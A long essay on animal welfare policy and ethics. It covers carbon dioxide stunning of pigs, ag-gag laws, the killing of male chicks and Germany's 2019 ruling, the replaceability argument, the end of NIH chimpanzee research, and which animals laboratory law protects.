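About 90% of pigs in England and Wales are killed with carbon dioxide, according to the *Opinion on the welfare impacts on pigs of high concentration CO2 gas* (2025) by the Animal Welfare Committee, the British government's expert advisers. A moving gate pushes five to seven pigs into a metal cage called a gondola, and a motor lowers it into a pit of the gas, which stays there because it is heavier than air. Several gondolas usually travel round a loop. *Pig welfare and ethical considerations during abattoir stunning* compares the machine to an underground Ferris wheel, and notes that the gas concentration can already reach 70% one cage below the entrance. British slaughterhouses must keep the pigs in the gas until they are dead, while EU slaughterhouses may bring them out unconscious and then bleed them.

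Verhoeven, Gerritzen and colleagues (2016), in *Time to Loss of Consciousness and Its Relation to Behavior in Slaughter*, timed pigs' behavior and loss of consciousness in the pit. They fitted the pigs with electrodes to record brain activity and lowered them in pairs, 24 into 80% carbon dioxide and 24 into 95%. The table gives average times in seconds from the start of the gondola's descent.

| Event | 80% carbon dioxide | 95% carbon dioxide |
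|---|---|---|
| Sniffing, the first sign that the pig notices the gas | 18 | 7 |
| First attempt to back away (42 of the 48 pigs) | 22 | 10 |
| First gasp | 23 | 9 |
| First jump (23 of the 48 pigs) | 34 | 14 |
| First muscular contractions (45 of the 48 pigs) | 36 | 20 |
| Complete loss of posture | 44 | 26 |
| Unconsciousness, judged from brain activity | 47 | 33 |
| Almost no brain activity | 75 | 64 |

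On these averages, a pig was conscious for about 24 seconds after its first gasp at either concentration. The stronger gas took effect sooner but did not shorten the distress. None of the pigs had gasped or jumped when they rode the gondola in ordinary air on the two previous days, so the gas caused these reactions, not the ride.

The gas hurts because it dissolves in the moisture of the eyes, nose, mouth and lungs and forms carbonic acid, which activates pain receptors. It also causes "air hunger", an urgent need to breathe. In people, air containing 7% carbon dioxide is enough to make this feeling intense. Breathing harder gives a pig no relief, because each deeper breath draws in more of the gas.

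Experts disagree about how long the suffering lasts. The Animal Welfare Committee treats a pig's collapse as a sign that it has lost consciousness and maintains that convulsions never start before then. Verhoeven and colleagues recorded contractions before collapse, and before unconsciousness, in most of their pigs. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the contractions they counted included vigorous struggling as well as seizures. But if their brain recordings are right, pigs collapse a few seconds before they lose consciousness, so collapse is not a reliable sign of it.

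There is much less disagreement about whether pigs suffer at all. In *Welfare of pigs at slaughter*, an official opinion of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) wrote that concentrated carbon dioxide is "highly aversive and causes pain, fear and respiratory distress". They traced 29 of the 30 hazards they found in pig slaughter to staff, so better training could reduce those hazards. They listed no preventive measure for exposure to the gas, because the suffering comes from the method itself, and recommended switching to less aversive gas mixtures.

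### Why the method has lasted

In 2003 the committee's predecessor called CO2 stunning of pigs unacceptable and asked for it to end within five years. The committee repeated the request in 2025, again with a five-year deadline. The method's share of British pig slaughter had meanwhile risen from 52% in 2013 to 90% in 2025, according to a campaign group's figures cited in Plant Based News' *UK Government Announces Planned End Of CO2 Stunning For Pigs*.

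Slaughterhouses like the method because it is fast, needs few skilled staff and produces good meat. It also has a welfare advantage, because pigs can stay in groups. Automated electrical stunning knocks a pig out almost instantly, but workers must first drive the pigs into single file, which frightens them. Even at an improved plant in PigStun, an EU research project, workers had to push about half the pigs along with a brush and used an electric prod on about 4%.

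This is a reasonable defence against electrical stunning but a weak one against argon. Argon is also heavier than air, so it works in a converted pit with the pigs in groups, and they make almost no attempt to escape it. But they have to stay in it about 40% longer, which slows the line unless the slaughterhouse adds equipment.

FarmingUK's *CO₂ stunning ban could triple costs for UK pork processors, report warns* gives estimates from a study commissioned by AHDB, an agricultural industry body. Stunning costs about £0.42 per pig with carbon dioxide, £1.11 with electricity, and between £1.36 and £1.49 with argon. The most expensive option would add about 1.2 pence per kilogram to the cost of a 90-kilogram carcass, though companies also fear disruption and lost capacity.

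EU lawmakers knew about the problem when they wrote the 2009 regulation. In a passage quoted by Eurogroup for Animals (2019), they said they had left out a phase-out of carbon dioxide because it was "not economically viable at present". In 2026 Commissioner Várhelyi, who is also responsible for the plan to end hen cages, wrote that the rules did not need to change because slaughterhouses may already use the alternatives (FarmingUK's *EU rules out CO2 pig stunning ban as UK weighs phase-out*). But a company that switches alone has higher costs than its competitors, as does an egg farmer who gives up cages before his neighbours.

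Britain may go further. In October 2026 the government proposed a ban on stunning pigs with carbon dioxide and opened a consultation that runs until 21 December. It prefers a three-year transition, according to Food Ingredients First's *UK plans CO₂ pig stunning ban as welfare groups press for change*. The head of the meat processors' association replied that research had not yet found a substitute that could handle enough pigs. In an open letter reported in Vet Times' *Defra consults on plans to phase out the use of carbon dioxide* (2026), another trade group warned ministers that production could move abroad while British shoppers kept buying pork from pigs stunned with the same gas. The group's warning is a fair objection to a ban without import rules.

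### How slaughter left public view

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, Londoners could hardly avoid the slaughter of animals. Drovers took cattle through the streets to the live market at Smithfield, and butchers killed animals in nearby yards and cellars. The live market moved to Islington in 1855. Paris had already moved its slaughtering into public abattoirs away from the centre. Reformers worried about filth, disease and traffic, and also about how seeing so much bloodshed affected people.

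American meatpackers at first let the public watch slaughter. Chicago's slaughterhouses ran guided tours, and visitors came to see pigs die on a production line that was famous at the time. In the second half of the twentieth century, companies moved to rural towns, where land and labour were cheaper and the animals were close by. Consolidation has since left fewer slaughterhouses where anyone could see the killing. In England, 79 slaughterhouses killed pigs in 2024, nearly 100 fewer than in 2000, and only ten of them specialised in pigs.

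Even people who work in a slaughterhouse may see very little killing. The political scientist Timothy Pachirat took a job at one in the American Midwest in 2004 and described it in *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011), named for how often the plant killed a cow or bull. It killed about 2,500 a day. Pachirat counted 121 jobs on the kill floor. One worker, the "knocker", fired a steel bolt into each animal's head, and others told Pachirat that only the knocker really killed. Walls separated the live cattle from the carcasses, so someone who hung livers all day might never see a living animal. The division of labour made the line efficient, but let everyone except the knocker feel that somebody else was responsible.

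### Ag-gag laws

Since outsiders rarely get in, much of what the public knows comes from activists who take jobs in the industry or hide cameras there. Ag-gag laws penalise this kind of investigation. American states have tried several versions:

- **Bans on recording.** Idaho's 2014 law made it a crime to film a farm's or slaughterhouse's operations without the owner's consent.
- **Bans on access by deception.** Iowa's 2012 law made it a crime to get into an agricultural facility under false pretences, or to lie on a job application in order to do something there without permission.
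- **Duties to hand over footage.** Missouri's 2012 law requires farm workers who film what they believe is abuse to give the recording to the police within 24 hours.

The Missouri rule may stop some abuse sooner, but it can also keep an investigator from gathering the weeks of footage she would need to show a pattern. If she reports on her first day, she gives herself away, and her employer can blame a single careless worker.

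Most challenges to these laws rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The results have varied.

| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2012 | Federal district court, 2017 | Struck down |
| Idaho, 2014 | Ninth Circuit, 2018 | Struck down the bans on filming and on lying to get in, but kept those on lying to obtain records or to get a job with intent to cause harm |
| Kansas, 1990 | Tenth Circuit, 2021 | Struck down the main provisions |
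| Iowa, 2012 | Eighth Circuit, 2021 | Upheld the ban on lying to get in, struck down the one on lying to get a job |
| North Carolina, 2015 | Fourth Circuit, 2023 | Stopped the state from applying it to newsgathering |
| Iowa, 2019 and 2021 | Eighth Circuit, 2024 | Upheld both |

The courts disagree about whether lying to get into a facility does enough harm for a state to punish it. The Ninth Circuit thought it did not, while the Eighth Circuit treated the resulting trespass as a harm in itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Kansas and North Carolina cases, so the answer still depends on the state.

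Iowa's newest law avoids some of these difficulties by punishing trespassers more severely if they use a camera. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that trespass already harms an owner's privacy and property, and that trespassers "exacerbate that harm when they use a camera" (DTN Progressive Farmer's *Court Sides With Iowa on Ag Trespass* (2024)).

Animal rights campaigners challenged the law again, this time more narrowly. They objected to its use against people who film in a place otherwise open to the public and stay when the owner has asked them to leave but has not asked them to stop filming. They lost in April 2026 (John M. Simpson, *PETA Strikes Out in Challenge to Iowa “Ag Gag” Law*). The judges did not decide whether the First Amendment protects recording by trespassers, because they thought the law would survive even if it did (Bloomberg Law, *Iowa Advocacy Group’s ‘Ag-Gag’ Law Challenge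 Rejected on Appeal*, 2026).

Australian law can go further and restrict publication. In 2022 the High Court voted four to three to uphold New South Wales rules against possessing or publishing footage from illegal surveillance, at least where the publisher took part in the trespass. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only a narrower implied freedom to communicate about politics.

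Supporters of these laws defend them on grounds of privacy, property and biosecurity. A farm may be somebody's home, and an intruder can carry a disease that kills the whole herd. These are good reasons to punish people for breaking in, but much weaker reasons to stop an employee from filming, because she has already passed through the hygiene controls and filming adds no risk of infection.

The wording of some laws suggests that they are also meant to protect sales. Iowa's governor welcomed the 2024 rulings because people could no longer enter agricultural facilities intending "to cause physical injury or economic harm" (Pork Business' *Federal Court Upholds Iowa ‘Ag Gag’ Laws*). A truthful film that puts shoppers off pork arguably causes economic harm.

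### What people do when they find out

Ag-gag laws may themselves damage the industry's reputation. Robbins and colleagues (2016), in *Awareness of ag-gag laws erodes trust in farmers and increases support for animal welfare regulations*, ran an experiment with about 700 Americans. Those who read about the laws trusted farmers less than those who did not, and supported rules to protect farm animals more. The readers learned only that some states restrict filming, so the experiment measured their reaction to secrecy rather than to slaughter.

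Evidence about what people buy is less encouraging for campaigners. *Impacts of Animal Well-Being and Welfare Media on Meat Demand* (Tonsor and Olynk, 2011) compared American meat purchases with the amount of press coverage of animal welfare. More coverage went with slightly lower demand for pork and poultry, but not for beef. People mostly shifted their spending to non-meat foods rather than to other meats. These were newspaper articles, though, which are much milder than footage of a pig gasping.

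Less controlled evidence comes from Britain, where Compassion in World Farming commissioned a poll in 2026 on stunning pigs with carbon dioxide. Price reports the results in *New Polling*. In Wales, 78% of respondents did not know that the method hurts pigs' eyes, noses and throats, and 79% found it unacceptable. Among those who bought pork, 86% said they would pay an extra three pence per kilogram for a more humane method. The share who would actually pay is probably lower, because a campaign group paid for the poll and the extra charge was hypothetical. Those who agreed to pay more would still be buying pork.

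A group called Project Slingshot had already put up posters across the London Underground about "gassing pigs" that encouraged people to stop buying pork (LBC's *Stunning of pigs before slaughter to be banned in victory for animal*). The government proposed replacing carbon dioxide with argon and electricity. The group welcomed the end of carbon dioxide stunning but considers the replacements inhumane too.

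Some rules let officials, but not the public, see what happens in slaughterhouses. Since 2018, English slaughterhouses have had to run cameras wherever there are live animals, keep the recordings for 90 days, and let official vets watch them. Most English pigs are killed in gas systems. Seven years after cameras became compulsory, the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the government, found that the footage it saw from these systems was inadequate for judging the pigs' welfare. It recommended putting cameras inside the gondolas.

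### Does limited compassion depend on concealment?

The legal scholar DeCoux (2009), in *Speaking for the Modern Prometheus*, argues that animals will keep suffering until abolitionists show people that suffering in pictures and stories. She points out that images helped the campaigns against child labour and for civil rights. She also thinks welfare rules can help hide suffering. She imagines a slaughterhouse owner who announces a programme to give thirsty cattle water but never gives them any. When a passing driver reports a thirsty cow, the company reassures him that it has a programme. The word "stunning" may reassure people in the same way when it refers to 24 seconds of gasping.

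Many of the people who know most about slaughter don't object to it, which suggests that concealment isn't the main reason people accept it. The Animal Welfare Committee describes the pigs' suffering in detail and still considers it permissible to use animals for important human benefits, provided that people protect the animals' welfare as far as possible. EFSA's experts recommended a different gas. Most farmers and slaughterhouse workers know what happens and keep doing the work, though this is weaker evidence because those who couldn't bear it may have left.

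Governments had the scientific advice on carbon dioxide stunning by 2004 and let the method continue because the alternatives cost more, so ignorance does not explain its survival either. Public ignorance probably made this easier, since hardly anyone complained. The British proposal followed a long campaign to tell people about the method, but it also followed shortages of carbon dioxide, so publicity may not be the only cause.

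Concealment therefore seems to protect particular methods more than it protects the use of animals. Martin's Act of 1822 fits this view, since it punished the beating of cattle but still allowed their slaughter. When Parliament passed it, people in London could see drovers beating cattle on the way to Smithfield, and everybody knew the cattle would be slaughtered.

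## The killing of male chicks: whether a painless death is a harm

A person can object to gassing pigs with carbon dioxide because it makes them gasp, without deciding whether death itself is bad for a pig. That question is harder to avoid with male chicks in the egg industry, because hatcheries kill them within about a day of hatching, before a farm has had time to crowd or injure them. If the practice is seriously wrong, it must be mostly because the chicks die.

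### Why hatcheries kill the males

Since the 1960s, breeders have kept separate lines of chickens for eggs and for meat. Males from the laying lines do not lay eggs, and they grow too little meat to cover the cost of their feed. About half of the chicks are male, so workers sort the chicks by sex at a day old, keep the females and kill most of the males.

Hörning's *Zur Umsetzung des Kükentötungsverbots in Deutschland* reports that German hatcheries usually killed male chicks with carbon dioxide and passed the bodies on as food for birds of prey, among other uses. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, told The Independent for *Millions of male chicks may be crushed or gassed to death* that most British hatcheries use inert gas, which can take up to two minutes to kill a chick. EU law also allows maceration, in which a machine shreds chicks up to 72 hours old. Maceration looks worse than gas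 but probably hurts less, because death is almost instant when the machine works properly. Chick killing is therefore only an approximate example of killing without suffering.

German hatcheries killed about 45 million male chicks in 2012. FarmingUK reports that the European Commission's leaked draft law puts the EU total at around 330 million a year. A company's project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives a worldwide figure of 6.5 billion, but the company was developing a machine to replace the killing and had a reason to choose a high estimate.

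### The German ruling of 2019

Germany's Animal Welfare Act forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm "without reasonable cause". In 2013 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia told its local authorities to use this clause against hatcheries. One hatchery that received an order was killing about 200,000 male chicks a year and giving away roughly as many alive. It sued and won twice, the second time in 2016, when the higher court in Münster called the killing "part of the process for providing the population with eggs and meat" (DW, *German court allows mass culling of male chicks*, 2016).

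The Federal Administrative Court, in *The killing of male chicks will only remain permissible* (2019), rejected most of that reasoning. It held that killing a chick harms it, whether or not it suffers, because the German act protects an animal's life as well as its well-being. The hatchery therefore needed a reasonable cause for the killing itself. Few countries' laws protect animals' lives in this way. The English test of unnecessary suffering, for example, does not prohibit humane killing.

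The court held that a cause is reasonable if it serves a human interest that deserves protection and outweighs the animal's interest in the particular circumstances. The judges accepted that saving money is an interest that deserves protection, but held that making economic sense is not enough to make a cause reasonable. They applied present-day ethical standards rather than those of 1972, when parliament passed the act, partly because Germany had added animal welfare to its constitution in 2002.

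The court then found that the hatchery's interest did not justify the killing. Hatcheries incubate these eggs knowing that half of the chicks will be useless to them and that they will kill those chicks at once unless somebody takes them. The court concluded that this practice gives a male chick's life no value in its own right and so does not balance the animal's interests against the owner's at all.

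German farmers may still slaughter healthy animals, so the judges had to explain how killing male chicks was different. They said that people slaughter an animal to use it, whereas a hatchery kills a male chick as early as possible to avoid an expense.

This distinction is weaker than the rest of the ruling. A broiler killed at five weeks loses nearly as much of its possible life as a chick killed on its first day. The broiler's life has value to the farmer, but that isn't value in its own right either, and some of the dead chicks were also useful as feed. The distinction describes the producer's attitude well but has little to do with what the bird loses.

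The hatchery still won its case. Officials and legislators had accepted the killing for decades, and by 2016 it was foreseeable that machines would soon identify male eggs before they hatched. An immediate ban would have forced hatcheries to arrange for millions of cockerels to be reared and then, probably soon afterwards, to convert again to the new machines. The court decided that avoiding this double conversion was itself a reasonable cause for continuing the killing for a limited time. It set no end date because it only had to judge whether the 2013 order had been lawful.

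The judges put the transition inside the definition of "reasonable cause" because killing a vertebrate without such a cause is a crime in Germany, and they saw no basis for tolerating a crime for a few years. As a result, killing the same kind of chick could be lawful or criminal depending on how soon a cheaper alternative would arrive.

### Sexing eggs instead of chicks

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (2021) banned the killing of domestic chicks, starting in January 2022. Hatcheries could instead rear the males or use "in-ovo sexing", which identifies the sex of an embryo inside the egg. Some machines test fluid from the egg for hormones, while others shine light into the egg and analyse the light that comes back. Workers then remove the male eggs from the incubator.

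Rearing was mostly a stopgap. German hatcheries set aside 10.6 million cockerels for fattening in 2022 but only 3.1 million in 2025, according to the federal food agency BLE's *Bericht zur Markt- und Versorgungslage Eier 2026* (2026).

Sexing moves the killing to an earlier stage, so the timing matters. A chick hatches after about 21 days. From 2024, the 2021 law would have allowed hatcheries to destroy embryos only up to the sixth day of incubation, but in July 2023 legislators moved the limit to the twelfth. The Deutscher Tierschutzbund, an animal protection federation, had told parliament that pain could not be ruled out from the seventh day, and that the methods then available were as unacceptable as killing chicks. The FLI, the federal animal health institute, advised that science had not established when chicken embryos begin to feel pain. The later limit may be safe, but on this evidence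 legislators chose it without knowing whether embryos could feel pain by then. The machines also make mistakes. In Switzerland, which is switching to the same technology, they miss 2% to 5%, the industry's president says in Stäubli's *Kein Kükentöten mehr* (2025).

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of more than ten. The leaked EU draft puts it at about 0.1 euro cents per egg. Wageningen University in the Netherlands calculated that prices would have to rise by around 1.15 cents, according to FarmingUK's *Dutch and German markets to end chick culling from 2026*. *In-Ovo Sexing has Now Hit 20% of the Market in the EU*, by Innovate Animal Ag, a group that promotes the technology, puts the cost at less than one cent. The gap may be partly because the draft estimates production costs and Wageningen estimates prices. A German who eats 252 eggs a year, the 2025 average, would pay between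 25 cents and €2.90 more a year, depending on the estimate.

Even a small cost can send business abroad. The number of German hatcheries producing laying hens fell from 22 in 2021 to eight in 2025, though it had been falling before the ban. Press reports claimed that Germany had merely moved the killing abroad. Hörning found that these claims often lacked figures, but he thought imports of young hens had probably risen well above their earlier share of 10% to 15%. The brothers of imported hens may still have been killed in the countries where they hatched.

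Imported eggs raise the same problem. Germany bought 5.4 billion in 2025, more than two thirds of them from the Netherlands, according to Euromeat News' *Germany imported a total of 5.4 billion eggs in 2025*. The Dutch industry has its own plan to stop killing male chicks in table-egg production, which should cover much of this trade.

The European Commission's Livestock Strategy of July 2026 promised to propose an end to chick killing across the EU. The leaked draft would give most hatcheries five years to stop, and those that export chicks outside the EU ten. The campaign group Animal Equality, quoted in Heute's *Wozu EU-Tierschutzreform, wenn es Ausnahmen geben soll?* (2026), wants no exemption for chicks that become animal feed. Such an exemption could leave much of the practice intact, since many dead chicks already become feed.

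The industry is changing anyway. Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the EU's commercial laying hens came from sexed eggs in June 2026. In Norway the share is already around half, without any legal requirement. Italy's ban begins in January 2027.

### The replaceability argument

None of this settles whether a male chick loses anything when he dies painlessly. The German court took its answer from a statute. Philosophers who defend the painless killing of animals often grant that death is a loss but make the replaceability argument, which holds that killing a happy animal painlessly is no net loss if an equally happy one takes its place.

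The English writer Leslie Stephen gave an early version of this argument in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), where he remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because there would be no pigs without it. Henry Salt, a campaigner for vegetarianism, answered him in "Logic of the Larder" (1914). Salt argued that a person can be glad to have been born only because he already exists, and that before a pig exists there is nobody to do a favour for. He also warned that if people count creation as a gift, they can use it to excuse almost any later treatment.

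The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave the dispute its modern form in *Practical Ethics* (1979), which distinguished two ways of counting happiness. On the total view, people should increase the total surplus of pleasure over pain, either by making existing beings happier or by adding new happy ones. On the prior-existence view, they should count only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever they decide. Only the total view allows replacement, in which creating one happy being makes up for killing another.

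Suppose a smallholder can keep only one hen at a time over eight years. He can keep the same hen throughout, or kill each hen after a year and replace her with a new chick. Each good year is worth 10 units of welfare to the hen living it. A hen kept for all eight years is in poor health for the last three, which are worth 4 units each. The fear and handling involved in each death subtract 1 unit.

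| | One hen for eight years | Eight hens for one year each |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare while alive | (5 × 10) + (3 × 4) = 62 | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| Cost of deaths | 1 | 8 |
| Total view | 61 | 72 |
| Prior-existence view, after the first year | 51 | −1 |

On the total view, the smallholder should replace his hens, because he exchanges years of poor health for good ones. The last row includes only the first hen's welfare, starting from the day he has to choose. She has 51 units ahead of her if he keeps her, and she loses 1 if he kills her. Later hens are left out because they will exist only if he kills her.

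The result for the total view depends heavily on how much harm a death counts for. If it counts for more than about 2.6 units, or a quarter of a good year, one long life is better. The argument also fails if the animals' lives are bad, since replacing one miserable hen with another continues the misery. It works much better as a defence of careful smallholding than of raising fast-growing broilers in a shed.

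Male chicks are an awkward case for the total view because nothing replaces them. Killing a chick on the day he hatches produces the same total welfare as removing his egg on day twelve of incubation, apart from his few hours of life and any pain from the gas. On this view, sexing eggs has little benefit beyond the pain it avoids. If a reared cockerel has a good life, rearing him would be better than either, but German hatcheries have largely abandoned rearing. The difference between killing the chick and removing the egg is larger on the prior-existence view, at least if an early embryo is not yet a being with interests. In that case, only the hatched chick has a future to lose.

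Singer was also uncomfortable with the prior-existence view. Most people think a couple should not conceive a child now if they know it would live briefly and in agony. But if, as this view holds, a possible child's happiness gives the couple no reason to conceive it, Singer asked why its misery should give them a reason not to.

### Four replies

The most common reply is that death harms an animal by depriving it of the good things it would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, defended this account of death for humans in 1970, and it doesn't require the victim to understand death. On this account, even a painless death can be bad. But a defender of replacement already agrees that the first hen loses 51 units, and thinks the other seven hens make up for it. Rejecting his view requires a further principle, that a gain to one individual doesn't cancel another's loss. Tom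 Regan, a philosopher who argued for animal rights, made this point in 1983 when he complained that utilitarians treat animals as cups and care only about what is in them.

What a male chick loses by dying also depends on the life he would really have had otherwise. If the hatchery had spared him, he would probably have gone to a fattening shed and then to slaughter. If that life would have been bad, his early death did not deprive him of one worth having.

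Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), agrees that death deprives the victim of a future, but argues that it also matters how closely the victim is tied to that future by memory, anticipation and character. The strength of its "time-relative interest" in living is roughly the value of the future multiplied by the strength of those ties. If a chick could have 60 units of good life and its ties rate 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its interest is 3 units. A person with 400 units ahead and ties of 0.9 would have an interest of 360. An embryo that has never been conscious has ties of zero, so destroying it frustrates no such interest.

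This view fits what many people believe about chicks, embryos and adults better than the simple deprivation view does. But the multipliers are guesses, and nobody knows how to measure them for a bird. In a later essay, "Eating Animals the Nice Way" (2008), McMahan argued that even a discounted interest in living outweighs a diner's interest in meat, because the diner gives up only the difference between meat and the next best meal. He also denied that causing an animal to exist gives anyone permission to kill it.

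In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), Tatjana Višak argues that the seven later hens gain nothing by being created, so their happiness can't offset the first hen's loss. On her account, to benefit someone is to make her better off than she would otherwise have been. A hen who never existed would have had no welfare at all, rather than a welfare of zero, so there is nothing to compare her life with. Salt made the same point without spelling out this reasoning.

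Višak's view has a troubling implication. If creating a happy hen does not benefit her, creating a miserable one seems not to harm her. One can say that her suffering counts once she exists and that the breeder must relieve it, but this explains little if nobody can relieve it. The same problem arises for reforms that nearly everyone at the humane end of farming supports. A farmer who switches to a healthier breed gets different chickens, so no individual bird is better off than it would have been. Someone who holds Višak's view therefore needs another reason to prefer the healthier breed, while the total view easily provides one.

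Abolitionists object to the whole discussion. Francione says that welfarism rests on Bentham's assumption that animals have no interest in continuing to live, which he thinks is absurd because sentience exists to help animals survive. He describes much welfare law fairly, but his argument against the assumption is less secure. Pain may have evolved because it kept hens alive, but it doesn't follow that a hen cares about anything except the pain. The deprivation account supports Francione's conclusion better than his argument from biology does.

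The charge also does not apply to some of the views it is aimed at. On the total view, every year of life an animal loses counts, but killing it may still be the right choice. German law recognises that animals have an interest in life and still permits slaughter. People can accept that animals have the interest Francione insists on and still judge that other considerations outweigh it.

### Beings with plans

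Few defenders of replacement apply it to people. Singer explained why in terms of preferences. A woman halfway through training as a doctor wants to finish, and to see her children grow up. If someone kills her painlessly, her plans fail even if a new person grows up to have an equally satisfying life. A hen, on this account, has pleasures but no long-term plans, so another hen's pleasures are just as good. Singer accepted for a time that animals without self-awareness might be replaceable, though he insisted that factory farming did not meet the conditions. He later expressed doubts about the argument.

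The exemption therefore depends on the ability to see oneself as existing over time and to want things for later. That ability comes in degrees. Scrub jays hide food where they expect to go without breakfast. A newborn makes no plans, and a person with advanced dementia may make very few.

A defender could set a threshold of foresight and say that no one above it may be replaced. He then has to explain why a slight difference in foresight at the threshold decides whether an animal may be replaced, while larger differences above it change nothing. Some humans will probably fall below any threshold he chooses. He can protect them by appealing to their families, their potential or their species, but then their protection no longer depends on foresight.

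He could instead let protection rise gradually with the capacity. A hen with a little foresight would then be slightly less replaceable, and a chick would perhaps have hardly any protection. The scale also would not naturally stop at the ordinary human adult. Someone who plans decades ahead would have a stronger claim to life than someone who lives from week to week, and a being that planned much further ahead would have a stronger claim than both.

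## Chimpanzees, octopuses and mice: which animals the law protects

Animal welfare laws mostly list the kinds of animal they cover, rather than grading animals by how well they can plan, as philosophers may do. An animal that isn't on a law's list gets no protection from it, however much the animal can suffer. Whether an animal is listed might depend on how closely it resembles people or is related to them, how strong the evidence is that it can feel, how useful it is to humans, or how familiar it is. These factors usually overlap, so it takes unusual cases to tell which of them matters.

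### The end of chimpanzee research

In 2010 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to move its chimpanzees from Alamogordo in New Mexico, where invasive research was forbidden, to a Texas centre where scientists could experiment on them. The NIH expected to save $2 million a year. Campaigners, primate experts and the state's governor objected, and three senators asked for an independent study of whether research still needed chimpanzees.

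The result was the Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). NIH had asked only about scientific necessity, but the committee thought it could not judge necessity without considering ethics. It argued that a chimpanzee's genetic closeness to people makes it unusually valuable for some experiments and also demands a stronger justification for doing them. It advised NIH to allow biomedical experiments on chimpanzees only if:

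- no other suitable model, such as cells or another species, was available;
- researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people;
- giving it up would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

The last condition is stricter than the replacement rule in the Three Rs. It can rule out an experiment that requires chimpanzees if the disease is minor or the delay would be short.

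By these criteria, the committee found most current biomedical research on chimpanzees unnecessary. It made a possible exception for a few antibody drugs already in development, and it split evenly over whether a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees. Only 53 of the more than 94,000 projects NIH had active in 2011 used chimpanzees.

NIH accepted the criteria and decided in June 2013 to keep only 50 chimpanzees for future experiments. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for anything that might harm one. By that November NIH knew of no permit applications, and it decided not to keep the 50 either (NIH, 2015). Since May 2016 the only new chimpanzee research it has funded is noninvasive, such as observation (Dev, *NIH Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees*).

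The European Union bans nearly all experiments on great apes. Its 2010 laboratory directive lets a member state make a provisional exception only to preserve the species or to deal with a life-threatening or debilitating disease in people.

Monkeys are also close relatives of humans, but they gained little from this. The director of NIH wrote that its decisions were "specific to chimpanzees" and that research on other primates would continue. American laboratories reported about 104,000 nonhuman primates in 2024 (Donnelly, 2025, *Animals Used in Research*).

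Chimpanzees also got a retirement, which laboratory animals rarely get. Congress provided for sanctuaries in the CHIMP Act of 2000. In 2019 NIH decided that dozens of the animals at Alamogordo were too frail to travel to the federal sanctuary, Chimp Haven in Louisiana. Animal welfare groups sued, and a judge ruled that Congress had understood that older and sicker chimpanzees would go there (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022). NIH agreed to move them in November 2024, after it learned that their longtime caregivers were about to retire. One of them, Patricia, died during the transfer, probably from the anaesthetic (KIOS, *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven*, 2025). The last 33 that NIH owns are due to leave another centre, in Texas, during 2027 (VICE, *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*).

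Chimpanzees' likeness to humans probably helped them get a federal sanctuary. The declining need for chimpanzees made the research easy to give up, but it doesn't explain the sanctuary. Laboratories also stopped using rabbits in fever tests, and the rabbits have no federal sanctuary.

### Mice, rats and birds in American law

The US Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law on laboratory animals, covers "any live or dead dog" but excludes mice, rats and birds bred for research. USDA's *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004) sets out the exclusion. A wild mouse that a scientist catches for an experiment counts as an animal under the Act, but its pups born in the laboratory do not.

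Officials made this exclusion before Congress did. The Act let the Secretary of Agriculture decide which warm-blooded animals to add to a short list of named ones, and he used that power to leave out all birds and the most common laboratory rats and mice (Federal Register, 1999). An animal protection foundation sued the department, which agreed in a settlement to start writing rules that would include these animals. A research industry association tried to have the settlement thrown out but failed in September 2001. In May 2002, Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act, according to a timeline by Leary (2017). Laboratories had been about to face regulation, and no new evidence had emerged about whether mice feel pain.

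Committees still review work on mice at institutions with federal health funding. Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021) stress this protection for rodents in public research institutions in *#FactCheckNeeded*, a post for a group that defends animal research. But *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* points out that whole businesses and colleges can escape both the Act and the funding rules. Even at a well-regulated university, government vets don't make unannounced visits to check on the mice, and nobody publishes a national count of laboratory mice.

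In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, Carbone (2021), a laboratory animal veterinarian, used figures from 16 of the 30 institutions that receive the most NIH funding. They reported 5.56 million rats and mice and 39,024 mammals covered by the Animal Welfare Act, or about 142 rodents for each covered animal. He applied this ratio to the 780,070 covered animals reported nationwide and estimated that American laboratories used 111.5 million rats and mice a year. If rodents undergo painful procedures as often as covered animals do, about 44.5 million of them did so each year.

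This extrapolation is shaky. Bailoo and colleagues object that the 16 institutions held only 5% of the covered animals and included no private companies, which may use far fewer mice for each dog or guinea pig. EARA's *US rodent numbers row* reports that an industry association called the figure a huge overestimate. Carbone himself gives a range of 21 million to 195 million. Raising the rodents' share of all mammals from 99.3% to 99.6% adds more than 80 million animals. His count also includes mice that laboratories used only for breeding, or killed because they had the wrong genes.

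He has a good reply to the lowest estimates, though. A rival calculation put all American animal use at 14.6 million in 2015, and 16 institutions could hardly account for more than a third of that. Donnelly cites a 2023 estimate of 25 to 30 million mice and rats. The true figure is probably in the tens of millions or higher, and it will stay uncertain until the law requires laboratories to report it.

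### Octopuses, crabs and the Sentience Act

The British government instead commissioned a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to find out whether octopuses and crabs can feel. The team's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), covered cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and crayfish.

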